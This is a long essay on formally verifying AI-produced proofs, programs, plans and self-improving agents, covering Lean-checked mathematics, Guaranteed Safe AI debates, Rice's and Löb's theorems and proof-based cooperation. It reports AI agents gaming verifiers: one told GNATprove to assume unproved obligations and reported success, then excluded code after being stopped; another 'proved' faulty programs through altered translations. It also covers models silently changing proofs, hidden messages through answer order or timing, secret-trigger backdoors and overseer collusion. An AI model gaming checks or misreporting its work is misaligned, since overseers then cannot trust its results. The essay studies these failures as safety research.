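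Reports differ on how much of the collection has been verified in Lean. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), published two days after the release, gives 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, cites the collection's own figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42 per cent is about 156, so the two figures may describe nearly the same proofs. OpenAI has also promised to add more Lean proofs, so the dates could explain some of the difference. On either count, more than half of the material had no proof that a machine could check.

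A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in the unchecked part of the work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument and a construction on which two of the manuscripts depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. A checker is good at catching a wrong sign, because the next line of the proof doesn't follow. Human readers can catch one too, but they would have to work through hundreds of manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of summaries, at around 40 pages, overwhelming.

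Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that had no Lean version. For those, readers have to rely on the AI's reasoning or check it themselves.

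### Programs

A proof about a program requires a specification and a formal account of what each instruction does. The results of recent studies depend heavily on who writes them and how much of the work the AI has to do.

Yao gave AI models 423 specifications written in Lean. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The tasks included data structures, memory safety and arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. In the basic test, a model had five attempts at each task, with its reasoning mode switched off and no tools. In a second test, it had ten calls, and could use each one either to attempt the task or to search Lean's mathematical library. It could also reason before answering and build on its earlier attempts.

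| Model | Test | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 24.6% | $23.57 | 23 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic | 14.7% | $50.98 | 82 cents |
| GPT-5.4 | Ten calls | 60.3% | $65.06 | 26 cents |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ten calls | 36.6% | $25.88 | 17 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ten calls | 29.6% | $41.10 | 33 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ten calls | 22.5% | $16.42 | 17 cents |

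The last column divides the total cost by the number of tasks solved. The costs for the second test are somewhat low because they leave out any charge for reusing the earlier part of a conversation. With 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent. The large-number tasks were much harder than the rest, and with ten calls it solved only 19.4 per cent of them. A language model had translated more than half of the 423 specifications from another language, so some may not match exactly what their original authors meant.

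In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AutoRocq, an AI agent that works with Rocq, another proof assistant. It proved 30.9 per cent of a set of statements about existing C programs and 48.0 per cent of a set of purely mathematical ones. It also proved 12 statements about memory management in the Linux operating system, where older tools proved between 2 and 10. The lower success rate on programs may be partly because AutoRocq had to work with existing code, while the models in Yao's study could choose a program that was easy to prove correct. Steinhardt had made the same point about self-modifying AI.

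Lahiri's study, from Microsoft Research, used 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty versions of them. Programmers don't normally write Python with proofs in mind. An AI agent translated each program, its specification and the behaviour of the libraries it used into Dafny, a language with built-in verification. The agent then tried to prove that the program was correct or that it was faulty. With Dafny and a second verification tool combined, the system reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92 per cent of those verdicts were right. A language model that judged the programs without proofs gave a verdict on all of them, but only 72 per cent of its verdicts were right.

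Lahiri also let an agent do the translation and the proof together. It "proved" 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the faulty ones. The faulty programs don't meet their specifications, so the agent must have translated them into something that no longer matched the original task. The main system reduces this risk by hiding the goal from the AI while it translates. Most of its remaining errors came from wrong assumptions the AI had written about which inputs a program would receive. An outside check is therefore much weaker if the AI also writes the statement it has to prove.

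The programs in these studies are small. The median program in Lahiri's set is seven lines long, a tiny fraction of the length of seL4. Proofs can also become much harder when functions depend on one another. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which success fell by 92 per cent when a proof had to cover several functions together.

### Why wrong attempts became cheap

Before language models could write proofs, people had to write them by hand. Tu and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 took 22 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof code, eight times the length of the compiler itself. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, recall that a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team, but add that most companies would find the cost of such proofs hard to justify.

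Language models make many mistakes, which would normally rule them out for work that needs certainty, but the mistakes matter much less when a checker rejects invalid proofs. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a valid proof. If the attempts are independent, getting a valid proof takes 20 attempts on average and costs 2 dollars. The accepted proof is as reliable as one by an expert. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the one valid proof among 19 invalid ones, which might take longer than writing a proof from scratch.

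Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may fail at the same step every time. But a rejection usually includes an error message showing which step failed. AutoRocq completed one proof in 157 seconds even though 48 of the 59 steps it tried failed.

Wei and colleagues tested how much this feedback contributes. They had a language model write Java control programs for three machines: a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety controller and a robot that looks for chemical leaks. Their system, FORGE, translates each program into formal models, runs three verification tools on them and returns any failures to the language model as instructions for the next attempt. All 15 runs produced a program that passed every check, while none of the 30 programs that the model wrote in a single attempt did. When the model received only compiler errors, every run still failed.

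An AI that makes a million attempts at a proof also has a million chances to run into an error in the checker or a gap in the specification. If the system stops at the first accepted answer, it will keep an answer that was accepted only because of such a flaw. The small kernel and the ban on "sorry" and new axioms therefore matter more than they did when people wrote every proof by hand.

### Plans and policies

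A plan is a list of actions, and a policy specifies what to do in each situation. Neither can be proved safe on its own, because the result depends on how the world responds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore use a world model alongside the specification and the verifier. They want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided collectively. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. Where possible, it should be cautious and allow for more than can actually happen.

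The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If M is the world model and ε is the limit, it has this form:

> According to M, the probability that the system violates the specification is at most ε.

This is a mathematical statement, so an AI can supply the proof and a checker can accept or reject it. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct as computing time grows. The estimate has the same weakness as logical induction, because at any given moment it may still be too low.

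Suppose the hardware in the register example sometimes stores a wrong number. In the world model, the probability of this is at most one in a million for each write. The AI plans to write 2 and 6. The final setting can be bad only if at least one of the two writes goes wrong, so the probability of a bad setting is at most two in a million. If a bad setting costs 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is at most a fifth of a cent. The AI could prove these bounds from the world model, but the one-in-a-million figure has to come from people who know the hardware.

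The argument for doing all this extra work is that testing has limits. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to step in, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that this holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A developer could also train a model to behave harmfully only in response to a secret trigger, which testers would have almost no chance of finding. They compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade.

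Engineers could calculate the load on a bridge because they had a good theory of forces and materials. The plan needs a similarly good world model, and for the self-driving car that model would have to describe how other drivers react to the car. The specification is difficult too. A rule that an AI must never cause harm to a person needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to write, though theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications or world models, weighted by plausibility.

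Weighting each world model by its probability keeps doubts about the models in the result. Suppose people are 90 per cent confident in the register model above, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that the hardware is worse and the plan fails up to once in a thousand times. The limit on the probability of a bad setting is then 0.9 × 0.000002 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about one in ten thousand. That is some fifty times higher than the limit under the register model alone, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the hardware. Testing the hardware might lower the limit, which finding more proofs can't do.

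## What an accepted proof does not show

When a checker accepts a proof, people learn that a formal statement follows from the axioms of a theory. They can still go wrong by relying on it, because the statement may leave out something that matters or describe a world that differs from the real one. Some safe programs will never come with a proof. People also usually learn nothing about an AI from a proof about its output.

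### Properties that nobody specified

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software at the German company secunet. The human supervisor wrote no code, specifications or proofs, apart from one module. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

They worked in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal proof. A tool called GNATprove turns each program into proof obligations, which are statements it has to prove about the program. It reports any it can't prove, and the agent then changes the code or adds hints and tries again. The finished collection has about 78,000 lines and includes encryption routines, the protocols that protect web and VPN connections, and a messaging client. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, and Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

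For most modules, the obligations cover only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. A program can be free of such errors and still compute the wrong thing, so the number of obligations is less reassuring than it sounds. The parts that GNATprove showed to compute the right function are mainly those with simple mathematics, such as hash functions and the AES cipher.

The SSH module contained an error that its proof did not catch. SSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. The two computers agree on a secret, K, and compute a fingerprint of their exchange, H. Each then derives its encryption keys by hashing, in order, K, H, a letter that distinguishes the keys, and a session identifier. The agent swapped H and the letter, and GNATprove still proved all 1,190 obligations for the module. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program,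 also seemed to work because that stage depends on H and not on the derived keys, but the first encrypted message was wrong.

The proof was correct, but nobody had specified the order of the fields. Two copies of the agent's program would have worked together because both would have contained the same mistake. Only a test against somebody else's program revealed it.

In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, the agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number. This is right for the smallest version, which passed its official tests, but wrong for the larger ones. This kind of proof cannot rule out some other faults at all. Code that always gives the right answer can still leak a secret key through the time it takes to run, so Philipp measured timing with separate tools. The proofs also cover only the source code, and nobody had verified the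 compiler that turned it into machine code.

The agents sometimes reduced what had to be proved instead of improving the code. One agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't prohibit that too, because SPARK can't handle some necessary code, such as the part that connects to the network. A person therefore has to review what the agent leaves out.

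Critics of formal verification have long argued that it only replaces worries about errors in the code with worries about errors in the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but thinks the change is worthwhile. Writing a specification takes expertise, but far less work than writing a proof by hand, and he expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Philipp's figures also suggest that AI saves labor. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof, though he calls this single comparison illustrative.

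Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish their standards as formal specifications. The swapped fields would then have produced an obligation that GNATprove couldn't prove. This is a good solution for software that implements a published standard, but it helps less when an AI designs another AI, because no standard describes what the new AI should do.

Large projects often avoid the difficulty by proving something modest. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) cites a report in which Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries can't crash, given certain assumptions and limits on the input. That is useful, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Anthropic also acknowledges that the result is limited by how adequate its specifications and its models of the machine are.

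### Statements that change in translation

People usually start with a claim in ordinary language, and the formal version may not match it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this gives −1, but the expression equals 1.) When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the original proof was correct.

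Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean files needs m + 5, so it assumes more than the paper does. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean proof establishes the main theorem.

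An AI system that formalises a written proof uses it as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. This makes the two proofs likely to differ. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't settle whether the two match, because someone would have to check that translation too.

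If a lemma in the formal proof differs from its version in the written paper, readers who need only the main theorem are unaffected, but those who use the written lemma may be relying on a statement that has never been formally checked. A mismatch in the final statement is far more serious, as when Lahiri's agent "proved" that faulty programs were correct. To catch such a mismatch, people need to read the final statement and every definition it uses, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

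### When the world differs from the model

A proof about a plan also depends on the world model. Andrew Dickson wrote an essay against relying on such proofs for AI safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers him and other critics.

Dickson's main point is that a proof applies to a simplified picture of the world rather than the world itself. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a short circuit wouldn't stop its computer.

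The reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it allows everything that can really happen, because any disaster that is impossible in the model is then impossible in reality. For example, the prediction "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is true whether the temperature is 20 or 45. The same point answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail, since a model that predicts ranges can start from ranges instead of exact measurements.

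This reasoning is valid, but no proof within the model can show that the model allows everything that can happen. A more cautious model is more likely to do so, but fewer plans will pass. If a model allows a disaster after every action, it is certainly cautious enough, but no plan will pass. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated", commented under the reply that it was "risible" to claim that cautious models could also be informative enough to use, and asked for a demonstration project.

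Supporters of the plan would also monitor the system as it runs, and a simpler, safer controller would take over if events departed from the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if one believed there was a guarantee. That objection seems hasty, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. But safety then depends partly on whether the monitor detects a problem in time. The reply gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most people. They had no proven limit on the approximation's error, but a mistake in table tennis only loses a point.

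Dickson expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. The reply concedes that this may be true and describes a design in which short periods are enough. A capable controller runs the system, and a cautious backup controller can restore safety from a known set of states. The proof has to show only that the system will stay in that set for the next couple of steps. If that can't be proved, the cautious controller takes over. This design answers the objection wherever such a fallback exists.

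The two sides also discuss a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. According to the reply, it would be enough to test whether the virus can enter human cells, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the cells' surface. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss other dangers, such as DNA sequences that code for toxins. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original paper, proposed in a comment that the machine should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This requires no model of the body, and it is much easier to prove that the machine makes only sequences on the list. But the list's safety depends on what the board knows, and the machine can't make anything new until the board has studied it.

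Dickson also doubts that AI will help soon enough, because it is better at finding proofs than at building models. The reply cites a rise in success on a formal mathematics benchmark from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, but this is evidence about finding proofs, where Dickson had already granted that AI is stronger. The reply's other example, WorldCoder, is more relevant because it builds world models. Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but people would then have to trust that hardware as well.

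A very capable AI might also use a correct answer to send a hidden message. The specification for the two registers accepts 2 and 6 in either order, so an AI could signal something through the order it chooses. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one possible. If x must also be less than y, the AI can only give 2 and 6 or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter noticed that the AI could still send messages through how long it takes or how much energy it uses, neither of which appears in a model that contains only two registers.

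The reply concedes a good deal. It doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use such well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The defence is that secure infrastructure would leave a dangerous AI with fewer things to attack. That would be valuable, but it is less than a guarantee about the AI itself.

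### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that certification must fail even with a perfect specification and a perfect model. They usually start from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The two registers give a short proof for one case. Call a program safe if it never writes a losing pair. Take any program M that doesn't touch the registers, and build this one:

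```
run M
write 3 and 5 into the registers
```

The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that recognised every safe program would therefore recognise every program that runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, because someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. To prove the theorem for another property, one replaces the second line with a program that differs from an endless loop in that property.

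Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier of general AI can simultaneously be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time).

A verifier could in principle try every state of a real computer, since its memory is finite, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that in the worst case this takes far too long, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of computation. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. If the guarantee has to hold for finite systems of every size, there is a further obstacle, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

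Gumbau Mezquita then turns to AI systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and consider the group of programs that stay safe if they were safe and unsafe if they were unsafe. Under certain conditions, including that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program belongs to this group. He concludes that even if people know a program is safe, no algorithm can tell them whether its successor will be.

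This doesn't follow. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a successor that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. Such a successor is never safe, so if people know that a program is safe, they also know that its successor is not. The group is hard to identify only because it is hard to tell which programs were safe to begin with.

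A weaker claim is true, namely that for some rewriting rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program will have a safe successor. Suppose a program leaves the registers at 0 and only stores the text of another program M, and the rule replaces it with the two lines above. The first program is safe, but its successor is safe exactly when M runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

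*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also applies Rice's theorem, and finds that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it counts as generally intelligent. All of these results rule out a single method that gives the right verdict on every program, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the loop that searches for a pair with a given sum and product.

### The cost of refusing

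The standard reply to Rice's theorem is to reject any program that comes without a proof. If the checker's theory is sound, this rule never accepts an unsafe program. It is incomplete because it also rejects some safe programs, but Steinhardt didn't consider this a large loss.

Gumbau Mezquita includes the rule among his containment methods and agrees that the check is fast. Elsewhere he argues that anything able to supervise a general AI must be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor. That argument doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can be a small, simple program.

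Some safe programs can't be proved safe in the checker's theory, T. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in T and write 3 and 5 if it found one. If T is consistent, the program never writes anything. But T can't prove that the program never writes anything, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Refusing that program does no practical harm. The harm comes from refusing useful programs that may well have a proof that nobody finds in time. Lahiri's system, for example, reached no verdict on more than a third of its short Python programs. An AI that improves itself would also have to stop after every change and wait for the check, and waiting isn't always safe.

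Nobody knows how much useful work the rule would exclude. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks whose answers people can prove correct and unique, but got no estimate. Omohundro thinks the refusals are mostly deserved. He expects a complex system without a proof of safety to be unsafe, because he thinks powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness.

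### Proofs about the network itself

People could also try to prove something about the neural network itself instead of checking each output. The usual property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision. For a network that labels images, the statement might be that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

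A network with two inputs, x and y, is enough to show how such a proof works. It computes two intermediate values, replacing any negative result with 0:

- h₁ = x + y
- h₂ = x − y

Its output is h₁ − h₂, and an output above 0 means "yes". For x = 1 and y = 0.5, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose each input can vary by up to 0.1.

1. x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and y between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
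3. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the decision is always "yes".

These few sums cover infinitely many inputs. But if each input may vary by 0.3, the same method gives a lowest output of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the proof fails. The decision is still always "yes", because the output never falls below 0.4. The calculated minimum is too low because the method combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together. In a network with many layers, such errors build up. More precise methods track how the values depend on one another, but they take more computation.

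Treating each intermediate value as two cases, cut off at 0 or not, avoids the error entirely. A network with 300 such values then has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could rule out most combinations without trying them. They used it on experimental networks of this size that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. One property they checked was that a network never classifies the path as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range.

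Today's leading language models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and Hatfield-Dodds called reasoning about those numbers completely intractable. Supporters of guaranteed safety largely agree. Omohundro, writing when OpenAI's o3 was new, mentioned a fair amount of work on simpler networks but didn't expect such work to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

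Size isn't the only difficulty. The aircraft networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of numbers. Robustness is even easier to state, because it compares the network only with itself. Nobody has to define a cat to say that the label "cat" shouldn't change when the pixels barely do. (For the same reason, a network can be robustly wrong.)

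Honesty has no such definition. It concerns whether a model's statements match its beliefs, so a formal version would have to locate those beliefs in the model's numbers and specify what each sentence it writes means. Harmlessness depends on what happens after someone reads the answer, so defining it again requires a world model. The same instructions for mixing chemicals may help one reader clean a kitchen and another poison someone.

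Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to show that no specification of harm can be complete. He treats harm and its specification as uncertain quantities, O and I, and claims that whenever harm is ambiguous, the information the specification gives about harm, I(O; I), is less than the uncertainty in harm, H(O). The short paper doesn't include a full proof, and the general inequality he relies on also allows the two quantities to be equal. His result therefore depends on the assumption that harm can't be fully captured from outside, which is plausible but is most of what he wants to show. Young recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which are much easier to state.

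Supporters of guaranteed safety respond by requiring a proof about each output instead of verifying the network. This avoids the problem of the network's size, but it works only if somebody can write down a specification for the output to meet. Nobody has such a specification for a conversation with the model, so this approach provides no assurance there.

### What the agent of 2013 takes for granted

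Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has the same problem with specifications. They gave it a goal, G, and its proofs show that actions lead to G, whether or not G includes everything the designers care about. If G omits something, the agent will approve successors that also omit it, and the design has no equivalent of the test that caught the mistake in SSH.

The agent was also given a true description of its surroundings. The builder's argument starts from the claim that the successor acts only after finding a proof. If a hardware fault can make the successor act without one, that claim is false, and the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

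Rice's theorem doesn't stop the agent, because the agent already refuses every action that it can't prove good. As a result, it passes up good actions, as do people who use an outside checker.

An agent building a successor avoids the problem of unreadable networks only because we assume it can read the successor's design. If the successor were a large trained network, the agent couldn't establish even the first step of its argument. Löb's theorem creates an obstacle at the second step, and that obstacle remains even when the goal is right, the description is true and the design is fully readable.

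## Cases that fit neither use cleanly

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent judges proofs by its own theory and has to trust proofs its successor hasn't found yet, while people using an outside checker act only on proofs it has already examined. Designs that mix these features can show which of them causes the trouble with Löb's theorem.

### The Gödel machine

The starting code of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a value. It also contains a proof searcher, which tries pairs of a program and a proof. The machine switches to a program when the searcher finds a valid proof that doing so would raise expected utility. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's past and future, notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. According to *Gödel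 Machines*, each rewrite is the best one available, because the machine must first prove that searching for an alternative would not be more useful.

The machine sees a complete proof before it changes anything. But if the new code also acts on proofs, the machine has approved an agent whose later proofs it hasn't seen.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies this with a simpler agent, which has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in a theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it uses the fallback. The suggester can be very intelligent without anyone having to trust it. For ordinary actions, such as writing 2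 and 6 into the two registers, the verifier checks the suggester's proof from outside, although both are parts of the same agent, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere.

The agent runs into trouble when the suggester proposes that it turn itself into a new agent of the same design. To approve the change, the old agent needs the soundness schema for T, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder did. A Gödel machine is an agent of this kind whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, so it can't approve a successor that relies on the same theory.

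Rewrites that have nothing to do with proofs run into a related problem, because the machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. Suppose the rewrite writes 2 and 6 into the registers, for 20 dollars. If T is inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any action, so it might write 2 and 6 as well. The machine can't exclude this without proving that T is consistent, so it can't prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

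Schmidhuber (2005) acknowledged that Gödel's results limit the machine but wasn't worried, because if a rewrite can't be proved useful, people can't do much about it either. But in this case, a person who believes that T is sound can see in a few lines that the suggester and verifier together do at least as well as the fallback. The machine can't use that argument because it reasons in T. In an online discussion, two participants wondered whether a Gödel machine would ever make even one improvement to itself, and neither could answer. One of them added that the machine couldn't tentatively use RSA, a common encryption method, without first proving it unbreakable.

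### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents that use proofs internally. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| A player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
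|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who choose separately both defect and get nothing.

Now suppose that the players are programs, and each can read the other's code before choosing. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would earn 2 each, and neither player would gain by switching to another program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does.

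*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a paper from a MIRI workshop by Mihály Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, studies programs that don't depend on such details. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, perhaps written by different people, A is the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. T can represent both programs, so it proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

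It looks as if both could defect, since neither has a reason to cooperate until the other does. The following argument rules this out:

1. □(A ∧ B) → □A, and □(A ∧ B) → □B. A proof that both cooperate easily becomes a proof that either one does.
2. □B → A, and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So T proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates. When FairBot meets an exact copy of itself, the argument needs only a single statement P, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives □P → P directly from the code.

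Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder needed □φ → φ to follow from its successor's good reasoning. For two FairBots, □φ → φ is true because their code makes them cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation. They therefore cooperate with each other even if T is unsound. But they need a sound T to protect them from other programs, because an unsound T might "prove" that a defector will cooperate.

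James Payor later found a result that can replace Löb's theorem here. Payor's lemma is that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ:

1. φ → (□φ → φ), by ordinary logic.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ, by assumption.
4. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the proof of Payor's lemma needs no sentence that refers to itself. The lemma applies to two programs if each cooperates when it proves "if T proves that we both cooperate, then we both do". Demski wrote in an online discussion that he had lost interest in Löb's theorem as a route to tiling because results about probabilities looked strong enough. He still expected this kind of reasoning to matter for cooperation and hoped to base it on Payor's lemma.

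### Searches with a limit, and searches that fail

FairBot's search might never end, so a real program needs a limit of, say, k symbols per proof. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two copies still cooperate once k is large enough, even though each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on without end. The proof describes a search of length k without carrying it out. It has to include the number k, but a number a million times larger has only six more digits, so for large k the proof easily fits within the limit.

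Duclaux and colleagues used a different argument to settle a match that Critch and two co-authors had left open. The first program defects unless it finds a proof that the second cooperates. The second cooperates unless it finds a proof that the first defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. The first can't be the one that cooperates, because it would then have proved that the second cooperates when in fact it defects. So the first defects, and the second cooperates and loses 1.

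Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle again when a program has to prove that a search for a proof will fail. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against that program, but only because PA has no proof that the program cooperates. PA can't prove that it lacks such a proof, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in a stronger theory that includes the statement that PA is consistent.

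When searches are limited, a program could look for a longer proof instead. For each number n, the theory that Duclaux and colleagues use proves that it has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Nobody knows how short the proof of that statement can be, so some matches in their collection remain open.

Most of the work behind these results is an example of external use. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean, and Lean's kernel checked every theorem. Readers still have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and ten added definitions.

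If one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread, and varied how much each program learned about its opponent. In one setting, every population ended in defection when the programs' information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about which opponent they faced, and in full cooperation when it removed 48 per cent. This suggests that designers should control what an AI overseer can learn about the system it oversees. But the result comes from small programs with simple rules, and the researchers list bridging the gap between these and large neural networks as a main task for future work.

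### Replacing the checker

An outside checker is also a program, and people may want to replace it with one that is faster or uses a stronger theory. Suppose an AI writes a new checker along with a proof that it is reliable, and the old checker examines that proof. The new checker will accept proofs that nobody has seen yet, so the external use of logic now involves trusting its verdicts in advance. Whether Löb's theorem is an obstacle depends on what "reliable" means.

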